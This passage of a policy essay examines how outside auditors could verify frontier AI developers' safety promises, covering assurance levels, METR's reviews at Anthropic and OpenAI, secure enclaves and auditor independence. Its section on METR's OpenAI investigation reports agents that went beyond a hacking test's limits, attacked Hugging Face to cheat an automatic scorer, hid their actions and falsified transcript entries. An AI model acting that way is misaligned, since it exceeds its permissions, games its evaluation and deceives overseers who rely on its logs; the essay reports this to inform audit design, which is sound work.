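|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with reasoning text and output probabilities; filters on or off | Organisation chart, written statements, some documents, interviews about governance | Gaps between documents and practice; hidden models | $300,000–$600,000 |
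| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; computing records | Decision records, past incidents, interviews across several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Authority to examine any system, process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
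| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; checks on the hardware | Several separate audit teams; inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says. If the company promised a biological test in its framework and doesn't mention one in its release documents, she can report the discrepancy, but if the documents mention a test that never took place, she will probably believe them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that people in some other professions would not call this an audit.

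At AAL-2, the auditor bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. She repeats some of the company's tests, reads release checklists and records of disputes, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. She also checks that the model she examined is the one customers use. A sample finding for this level is that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". A compliance audit must reach findings of this kind, so AAL-2 looks like the lowest level that could support such an audit. An AAL-1 audit could uncover a violation, but a clean result would show little more than consistent paperwork.

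An AAL-3 auditor would watch major training runs and releases as they happened, leaving elaborate deception as the main remaining worry. AAL-4 is designed for a company that may be trying to cheat, and borrows from arms-control inspections. It would reward employees who reveal secret computing, and auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think this could eventually support an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would take the other's word.

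They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest this group might include, for example, any company that had produced a system within three months of the leader during the past year. They don't say who should be held to the two highest levels, which did not yet seem feasible.

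#### How far practice falls short

Brundage and colleagues concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not exist at the end of 2025. Outside assessments were voluntary, took place under confidential contracts, and covered a system at only one point in time. Companies often updated their systems without allowing a reassessment. The proposal describes AAL-1 as the highest level reached in existing practice.

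It says one of the first audits at that level was METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result.

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on computing, staff numbers and AI use. The assessment resembles AAL-2 in its length and use of interviews. But METR was estimating how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and did not set out to check whether the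 company had kept its promises.

### Cost, auditors and speed

Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates, but any company that Illinois requires to hire an auditor could easily afford $1 million for an AAL-2 audit. That equals the state's maximum penalty for a first violation, so the fine alone gives a company little financial reason to choose a thorough audit over a cheap one.

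The estimates may also be too low for audits that involve many AI agents. METR used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI supplied, in six days of investigating the Hugging Face incident. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for an entire AAL-1 audit.

Finding qualified people may be harder. The column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) objects that the Illinois law requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist. METR's work at Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, and they mainly studied one subject. Illinois requires frameworks to cover ten topics. Auditing all ten at the same depth would take roughly 275 person-weeks per developer, so five developers would keep more than 25 people busy all year. Many topics would need less work than METR's unusually difficult one, but few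 people currently have the skills to do any of it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest combining specialists, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole result. They also want to recruit university researchers, who already have many of the technical skills. An accounting firm could check the approval records, for example, while a biosecurity group ran the virus tests. These measures should help, but someone still has to check that the model in the approval records is the one the biosecurity group tested.

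Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An annual audit could be out of date before the company publishes it. Brundage and colleagues propose checking things that change slowly, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, and reviewing releases and incidents as they occur. Software would monitor the product for changes, and a finding would lapse when the conditions behind it no longer held. There is still no agreement on how large a change should invalidate a finding.

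The two highest levels face a more basic difficulty, because an auditor can't easily prove that a company has shown her everything. For example, an employee could carry the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year and, with heavy investment soon, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027.

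### Checking the evidence behind a risk report

In spring 2026, METR reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The review shows why auditors need to see a company's raw evidence.

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model in the report, scored so highly on most of the relevant tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to tell whether it was approaching the danger threshold. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

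METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the evidence behind that sentence. Five employees had initially given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds. But one of the five, whom Anthropic had counted as a no, never directly answered the question.

The survey had worse problems than one miscounted answer. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50 percent", so someone who thought the chance was 40 percent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was almost zero. The survey's opening also told employees that their answers would help Anthropic decide whether the model had crossed a danger threshold, which METR thought might have nudged them towards reassuring answers.

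METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated a major field of research. It needed Anthropic's documents to find the miscounted answer, which testing the model could not have revealed, but it could not have endorsed the conclusion from those documents alone.

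However, METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but Anthropic made no redactions. METR published a second version of the review that took account of the correction it expected Anthropic to make.

Other reviews have involved much less access. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of a later report. A reviewer who sees only the report can judge whether its argument makes sense but has to assume its facts are right. If METR had reviewed the spring report this way, it would probably have missed the miscounted answer.

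According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's framework requires outside review only if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic considers its report "significantly redacted". Since April, Anthropic has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request a review and approve the choice of reviewers. If the trust uses this power, it will be harder for management to avoid an inconvenient review.

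### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went beyond the limits of a hacking test, coordinated with one another and attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tried to find out why.

#### What METR saw

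OpenAI invited the investigators to its offices for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They also received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, with the full reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another.

On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection can easily mislead an investigator about what typical agents did. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board, some of which METR already had. METR then substantially revised its report.

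METR also tested whether the larger collection was complete. It picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this, it estimated that it had a bit over 90 percent of the relevant activity on the board. A compliance auditor could similarly pick product releases at random and ask for the approval record of each. She would learn far more from this than from a folder of approvals chosen by the company.

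#### What METR could not check

The agreement limited METR to seven questions about the agents and to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but METR did not investigate either. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its plans to prevent another incident were also out of scope.

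METR could not question the main model involved, an unreleased research model, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. METR also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure for data and had to request what it wanted.

METR's investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. Some copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR caught its AI analysts making mistakes and being too charitable to the agents they were studying. METR found no sign that the analysts had lied, but could not rule it out.

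METR also found that the agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The ones it noticed were small and obvious experiments, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find. Agents might alter their logs just as employees might alter a company's accounts, so auditors need a copy of the logs that the agents can't access.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It let METR quote only 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning, although METR's private report had more than 100. It also removed some information about how the research model was trained and used. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the text. METR admits that it made some judgement calls partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its main findings.

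#### What METR concluded

About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. Some agents tried to hide what they were doing.

At OpenAI's request, METR considered whether the test itself had contributed. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way. METR thought this drove agents to look for ways to cheat, which led them to the message board.

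METR learned a great deal about the agents this way, and testing through an API could not have produced the same account. But METR's work was not a compliance audit, because it left out most of what OpenAI did. A compliance auditor would have asked who at the company knew about the unauthorised message boards in May, what its rules required them to do, and who decided to go ahead with the July test. She would have needed incident reports, internal messages and interviews with managers. She could not have answered the most important questions under an agreement that restricted her to the agents' behaviour.

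### Which claims need which access?

The table below gives the least access with which an auditor could reasonably verify each type of claim. The first four rows build on the research into black-box, grey-box and white-box testing, and the rest build on the methods Brundage and colleagues describe for examining a company.

| Claim | Least access needed | What the auditor does | What could still be wrong |
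|---|---|---|---|
| The product refuses 99 percent of a defined set of requests | Black-box | Sends a large random sample to the released product | The model may behave differently when it suspects a test |
| The safeguards stop skilled attackers | Grey-box, with control over filters and information about how they work | Attacks the safeguards separately and together | A better attacker may succeed |
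| The model has no hidden ability to help make a virus | White-box, or at least permission to fine-tune | Trains the model briefly and tests it again | No known method can prove that an ability is absent |
| The tested model is the one on sale | Grey-box access to both versions | Compares how they respond, or their weights if she can get them | The company may change the product the next day |
| The company ran its tests before release, and the right person approved it | Outside-the-box: dated logs, approval records and interviews | Compares the records with one another and reruns some tests | Staff may have altered or withheld records |
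| The weights are secure | Outside-the-box: staff permissions, access logs and security tests | Hires specialists to try to break in | Nobody may have noticed an earlier theft |
| Staff follow the rules for using unreleased models | Outside-the-box: a list of models, computing records and agents' logs | Looks for models and uses that are not on the list | A small secret project may use too little computing to stand out |

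An API is enough for a compliance audit only if all the developer's promises are like the one in the first row. No serious framework is that narrow. California, Illinois and the EU's Code of Practice all expect developers to address matters such as security and internal decisions, which an outsider can't observe by querying a model.

An auditor with only API access can prove some violations, such as a refusal rate below the 99 percent the company promised. But she has to check every commitment before she can report that the company met them all.

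A compliance auditor who has to choose between a developer's model weights and its internal records should usually choose the records, along with API access and permission to interview staff. She would need the weights, or at least fine-tuning access, if the company claimed that its model lacked a dangerous ability. Records alone aren't enough, because a company can keep perfect records of a test that was too easy to pass.

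If a developer offers only an API, the auditor should limit her finding to how the product behaved and list the promises she couldn't check. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence, with a fair process for settling disagreements. If refusing didn't count against it, a developer with something to hide would do better to withhold its records than to let the auditor find the problem.

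## How can auditors get deep access without exposing weights and secrets?

Auditors can fine-tune a model or read its activations without holding a copy of its weights. They can work on the developer's computers, send experiments through a restricted interface, or run them in a secure enclave, which keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. All three have worked in some form, but the enclave trials have used models that are fairly small or that anyone can download. Nobody has publicly shown a full white-box audit of a leading proprietary model in an enclave.

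### The security objection

In April 2026, a small group from a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day the company announced its limited release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's credentials and located the model with the help of data from a breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up. Fortune (2026) adds that the group reportedly still had access when the story broke. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems.

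The intruders could use the model but reportedly had no copy of its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off. Someone who stole the weights could remove the model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning and then use it indefinitely, unmonitored, and Anthropic would have no way to stop them.

Every extra copy of the weights is another one to steal. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and it gives copies to five auditors who each have a 3 percent chance. If these risks are independent, the chance that somebody steals at least one copy is

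1 − 0.99 × 0.97^5 ≈ 0.15

or 15 percent. The numbers are invented, but a small non-profit probably can't defend itself against a foreign intelligence service as well as a large AI company can.

Outsiders can also do damage without stealing weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists seven types of risk. An evaluator might leak material by accident, reveal a way around the model's refusals, or tamper with the model. Someone might collect enough of its outputs to reproduce its abilities, or use an account that the developer forgot to close. The audit's findings can also be dangerous, since an auditor who shows that a model can design a virus may be left with a copy of the design. Even basic facts about a model can matter to competitors. *Auditing a frontier model without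 seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) notes that the size of a model's weights can itself be highly sensitive.

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, and their severity ratings are judgements, not measured rates of theft. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in stressing these risks. RUSI still recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

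Auditors also have secrets to protect. If an auditor sends her 500 test requests about viruses through an API, the developer can read them, and they may accidentally end up in the next model's training data. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of roughly half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

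All this is a strong argument against handing out copies of the weights, but a weaker one against deep access, because an auditor who wants to know whether fine-tuning brings out a model's knowledge of virology needs only the result of the experiment.

### Working on the developer's premises

The simplest solution is for the auditor to work at the company, in a secure room on a company computer, with staff checking whatever she wants to take out. In principle, she can run any experiment that the company's own researchers can. She can also read internal documents and interview engineers, which encryption alone wouldn't let her do. METR's staff have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI, although their published findings there came mainly from records, transcripts and interviews, not experiments on weights.

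Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site work but recognise it is hard to arrange. A small evaluator can't keep people at every laboratory, and a university researcher may not be able to move for three months. An on-site auditor could also photograph a screen or remember a trade secret, so the company should give her only the access her tests need and end it on a fixed date.

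The auditor has less protection than the company. The company owns the computer, so it can read the auditor's test questions, and it could load a different model from the one it claims. Most companies wouldn't do this, but an audit that depends on their honesty has little value.

### Sending in experiments

*Structured access* (2022) proposed letting approved researchers study a model more deeply through a cloud interface while the developer kept the weights. In 2023, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager investigated what access outside researchers would need for such work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites them, among others, for the conclusion that existing APIs did not offer deep or flexible enough access.

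To fine-tune the model in the virus example, the auditor would upload a virology question with its correct answer. The developer's servers would train a temporary copy of the model on this example, ask it her other questions, return the answers and delete the copy. To use a deception probe, she would upload her honest and dishonest statements, and the servers would build the probe and send her a score for each new answer.

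The developer has to decide how much data to return to the auditor. Suppose the model represents each word as a list of 10,000 numbers. The activations from one layer for 500 answers of 200 words would contain a billion numbers, while a probe that gives each word one score would produce only 100,000. A thief could learn much less about the model from the scores, but so could the auditor, because she couldn't search the activations for patterns she hadn't already thought of.

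*NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a working system of this kind. A researcher writes an experiment on her own computer, and the system runs it on a shared copy of a very large model. It works only with models whose weights are public, though the paper encourages commercial developers to adopt the same approach. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that outsiders can also use an API to study a base model, which has had no safety training.

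An interface can serve far more auditors than a secure room. But the developer can read the auditors' questions, and the auditors have to trust the developer about which model is running.

### An audit inside an enclave

A secure enclave addresses both problems. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into a chip, which uses them to derive a signing key. When an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so the company running the computer sees only scrambled data.

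The chip also computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short number calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can practically make a second file with the same one. The chip signs the hash, and this signed statement, called an attestation, lets someone check remotely what the enclave is running.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around this. With some checks that Trask and colleagues describe, it would work like this in the virus example:

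1. The auditor and the developer agree on the software that will run the test. Each builds it from public source code and calculates the hash it should have.
2. The enclave starts and creates a pair of encryption keys, one public and one secret. The chip signs a statement containing the software's hash and the public key.
3. Both sides check that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash is the one they expected. They also look for a random number that they had just sent, which shows that nobody is replaying an old statement.
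4. The developer encrypts its model for the enclave and uploads it. The auditor does the same with her 500 requests and the program that grades the answers.
5. The enclave decrypts everything, takes hashes of the model and the test, and runs the test in a sandbox.
6. The chip signs the result, 485 refusals out of 500, together with those hashes. The enclave publishes the signed statement in a public log, deletes its data and shuts down.

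If H stands for a hash, the final statement is

Sign(H(software), H(model), H(test), result)

Anyone can check the signature without seeing the weights or the requests. A valid signature shows that this test gave this result on this exact model, but not that the test was any good.

The design of Schnabl and colleagues releases only one overall result, which prevents a malicious auditor from smuggling the weights out in the answers. But the auditor would also want to read at least the 15 answers that weren't refusals, so the two sides would have to agree on how much text could leave the enclave.

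The developer's own code for running the model is another difficulty, because it may be secret and could leak the test questions. Trask and colleagues propose that a developer hide the sensitive parts of its code but prove that those parts use only approved functions that can't send data anywhere, such as adding lists of numbers.

#### How enclaves can fail

Both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer, including not to collude with the company running the computer. The software can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review of the enclaves that process WhatsApp messages for AI features. The security firm found 28 problems, including eight serious ones that could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy protections.

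An enclave also protects weights only while they are inside it. Anthropic warns in a paper on the technology that insecure backups could still leak them.

### What the trials have shown

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tried the idea with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset in place of real secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was on the same call. The evaluator could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would usually want to hide.

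Schnabl and colleagues tested their design the next year on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU. They had to compress the model because the Amazon enclaves they used had limited memory and no GPU. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words, cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on ordinary processors outside it and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7, but according to the paper's own prices, that is the ratio between ordinary processors outside an enclave and the GPU.

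The compressed model also answered 51.4 percent of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the uncompressed version. An enclave can certify that one model is a compressed copy of another, but it can't certify that the two are equally dangerous.

Newer chips have made the slowdown from encryption a minor problem. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of models with up to 397 billion parameters on eight GPUs. Encryption slowed a well-configured system by 1 to 3 percent and a badly configured one by 30 to 40 percent. Training slowed by 10 to 13 percent, which would be acceptable for an auditor's fine-tuning. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

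A secure enclave slows white-box tools more than it slows ordinary text generation. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran a UK AISI tool in an enclave to read the activations of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave platform, put the slowdown at 33 to 38 percent. A GPU normally replays a recorded sequence of instructions for each word. The tool has to turn the recording off, so the main processor sends the GPU hundreds of instructions one by one over an encrypted link. An eight-hour experiment would take about 11 hours, which an auditor could accept. But anyone can download GLM-5.1, so the trial did not have to protect a developer's secrets.

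#### Google's double-blind pilot

The first trial with real secrets on both sides came in August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with confidential questions. AVERI used prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts or responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers in their test, so they had more than a single score to work with.

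The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask et al.) acknowledges that the evaluators could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because rewriting Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash. Google owned the model and ran the computers, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. Moving the test to another company's cloud, with an independent verifier, would make it much more convincing.

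The model was also easy to test this way because it is lightweight and ran on a single GPU, although Google calls it "frontier-class". NIST has since begun working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

### Is the audited model the one on sale?

If a developer trains its model for two more days after the tests, as in the earlier example, the weights change and so does the hash. An auditor who compared the two hashes would see that the model had changed, but not whether the change mattered, because harmless compression also changes the hash. And if she relies on the developer to tell her the hash of the model on sale, the developer could report the audited model's hash and sell a different model.

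The best solution is to run the product itself in an enclave. In the last stage of Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the published audit and stops if they differ. Each answer to a customer then comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model. The hash would also have to cover the product's filters and instructions, because changing those can make the same model more dangerous.

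The results on newer GPUs suggest that enclaves can be practical for entire large models, although *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers them impractical because of their limited memory and speed. The paper instead proposes AFTUNE, in which the company commits to a record of its calculations so that an auditor can check a sample of them. Behavioural tests can't prove which version of a model a company is serving, as the paper says, but they can still catch some substitutions.

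*API-TAIL* (2026) tests for a company that secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. This is hard to detect because honest companies run the same model with different settings, which changes its answers. The test looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model under any normal settings. The researchers collected 143,955 responses from services offering two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. When a company replaced 10 percent of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time.

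That error rate is too high to accuse anyone based on one test. At 6.9 percent, an auditor who ran an independent test every month would have a 58 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The substitutes were also different models, and two days of extra training might change a model too little for the test to detect. For a proprietary model, the auditor would probably need the developer's help to calculate how unusual an answer was.

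A dishonest company could also evade statistical tests by recognising an auditor's questions and sending only those to the advertised model, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns. These tests are therefore most useful for deciding when to demand the hashes and serving logs.

### Confidentiality and staged publication

None of this technology controls what an auditor tells people afterwards. A contract can specify what she may see, where she must store it and when she must delete it, and can also let her publish in stages. If she found a way around the model's refusals, she could tell the developer immediately, give the regulator the full details, and publish a general description once the developer had fixed the problem. She would never include a working virus recipe in the public report.

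The contract needs a publication deadline, or the developer could hold back an embarrassing report by never finishing the fix. It should also let the auditor warn the authorities about a serious danger without the developer's permission. Tlaie and Farrell make a similar exception for whistleblowers when they discuss confidentiality. The auditor could publish a hash of her full report on the day she signs it. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the contents, but a court could later use it to check that nobody had changed the report.

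### What works on the largest models

| Method | Largest trial described here | Was the model secret? | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the premises | METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes | White-box experiments by visiting auditors |
| Remote experiments on internals | Very large open-weight models, in *NNsight and NDIF* | No | The same service for a proprietary model |
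| Questions and answers in an enclave | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on one GPU | Yes | A model that needs many computers |
| Reading activations in an enclave | GLM-5.1, on eight GPUs | No | Use with a developer's secret weights |
| Signed audit linked to the model on sale | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | No | Use in a large commercial service |
| Statistical tests of substitution | Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | No | Detection of small changes and deliberate evasion |

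On-site work is the only form of deep access that is ready for the largest proprietary models. These models can have more than a trillion parameters and need many connected computers. According to the OpenMined pilot, even the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about a model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* considers the underlying enclave technology ready for use, but not the interface that would let auditors study a model's internals without extracting its weights. The paper proposes a design for this interface, which still has to be built and tested.

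## Can an auditor stay independent of the company that pays it?

An auditor is much more likely to tell the truth if the company she audits doesn't choose her or set her fee, and if someone else repeats part of her work. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India, where a package of such changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Illinois and California both let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors.

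### How a developer gains influence

Suppose the auditor in the virus example is about to report that the model refused only 97 percent of requests, when the developer had promised 99. Her firm charges $1 million for an annual audit. The fee can't depend on the result, so the developer must pay even if the report is unfavorable. But the developer can hire another firm next year. If her firm had expected to keep the client for another four years, an honest report could cost it $4 million in fees.

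A developer can also influence an evaluator who charges nothing. It can refuse to let her test its next model, stop supplying the computing power she needs, or offer her a job. Kahn reports that people with the right mix of technical and governance skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. If her contract lets the developer edit the report, it can also remove or soften her findings.

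An auditor can favour a client without lying. Audits involve many judgement calls, such as whether fifteen failures in 500 are a "material" deviation, and an auditor who wants to keep the client might settle a few of them in its favour.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their emissions every year. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its auditor. Regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the results were unreliable, despite seemingly strict safeguards. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit that would cost roughly $800 to do properly at a typical textile plant. Many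 auditors were therefore probably skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories, picked about half at random, and changed four things for that half:

- A random draw decided which auditor each factory got.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
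- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings.

To set the accuracy bonus, the researchers gave each auditor a score for each pollutant:

score = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of repeat readings

They then averaged the scores, and a perfect match scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

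The old system was as bad as people had thought. Its auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but in the repeat readings, 59 percent did. The auditors placed 73 percent of factories just below the limit, compared with 19 percent in the repeat readings. They seem to have invented numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this to about 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the factories under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding better auditors.

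The factories also polluted less under the new system, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, reports a 28 percent reduction. The size of this effect is less certain than that of the effect on auditors, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

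Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its utilities over 70 percent of the time when the factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10 percent of the time for small violations.

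Duflo and colleagues made the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the repeat checks. If the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, a randomly assigned auditor might still skip the measurements. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

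Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to factories across the state in 2015. Software now makes the assignments, so neither officials nor auditors can influence them, and the factories pay a fixed fee.

### Would this work for a handful of AI developers?

The experiment began with 42 audit firms, whereas perhaps a handful of organisations could verify AI developers, and only about five developers would need a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act. With three auditors, random assignment would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one, but each auditor would soon be assigned the same developer again.

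Conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further. A regulator could hardly assign Accenture to audit Anthropic while the two companies are investing together in evaluation. And if only one available group can competently test whether a model helps with viruses, the regulator can't choose that group at random. It could instead assign the lead auditor at random and let the auditor hire the specialists.

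Some AI findings are as easy to repeat as a pollution reading. A second team can resend the 500 virus requests or ask for the approval record again. Suppose an inspector rechecks each of an auditor's findings with a probability of 20 percent, and the auditor has invented ten of them. The chance that the inspector rechecks at least one of those is

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

or 89 percent. But no regulator could pay a bonus for correctly judging that a model's catastrophic risk is acceptable, because nobody knows the right answer.

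A regulator could get around this by planting something for the auditor to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman, who proposes secretly changing what a monitor is watching to see whether he reports the change. Researchers already plant flaws in AI models to test investigation tools. With a developer's cooperation, an inspector could put a false approval record in the files and see whether the auditor reported it. This would test the auditor's honesty as well as her skill, provided she didn't know it was a test.

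Honest reports also changed behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator shut factories down. Illinois's fines are probably too small to have the same effect on a frontier developer.

Duflo and colleagues think a concentrated market could help in one respect, because a well-known auditor has more reputation to lose. But they note that American experience suggests reputation alone doesn't keep reports reliable, even when a few firms dominate.

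### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had built its reputation over almost 90 years when it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron went bankrupt the next year after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. The partner in charge must hand over the client after five years, and a committee of independent directors, instead of the executives, hires the auditor. If a member of the audit team takes one of the client's top finance jobs within a year of working on the audit, the audit firm has to give up the client. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects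 audit firms.

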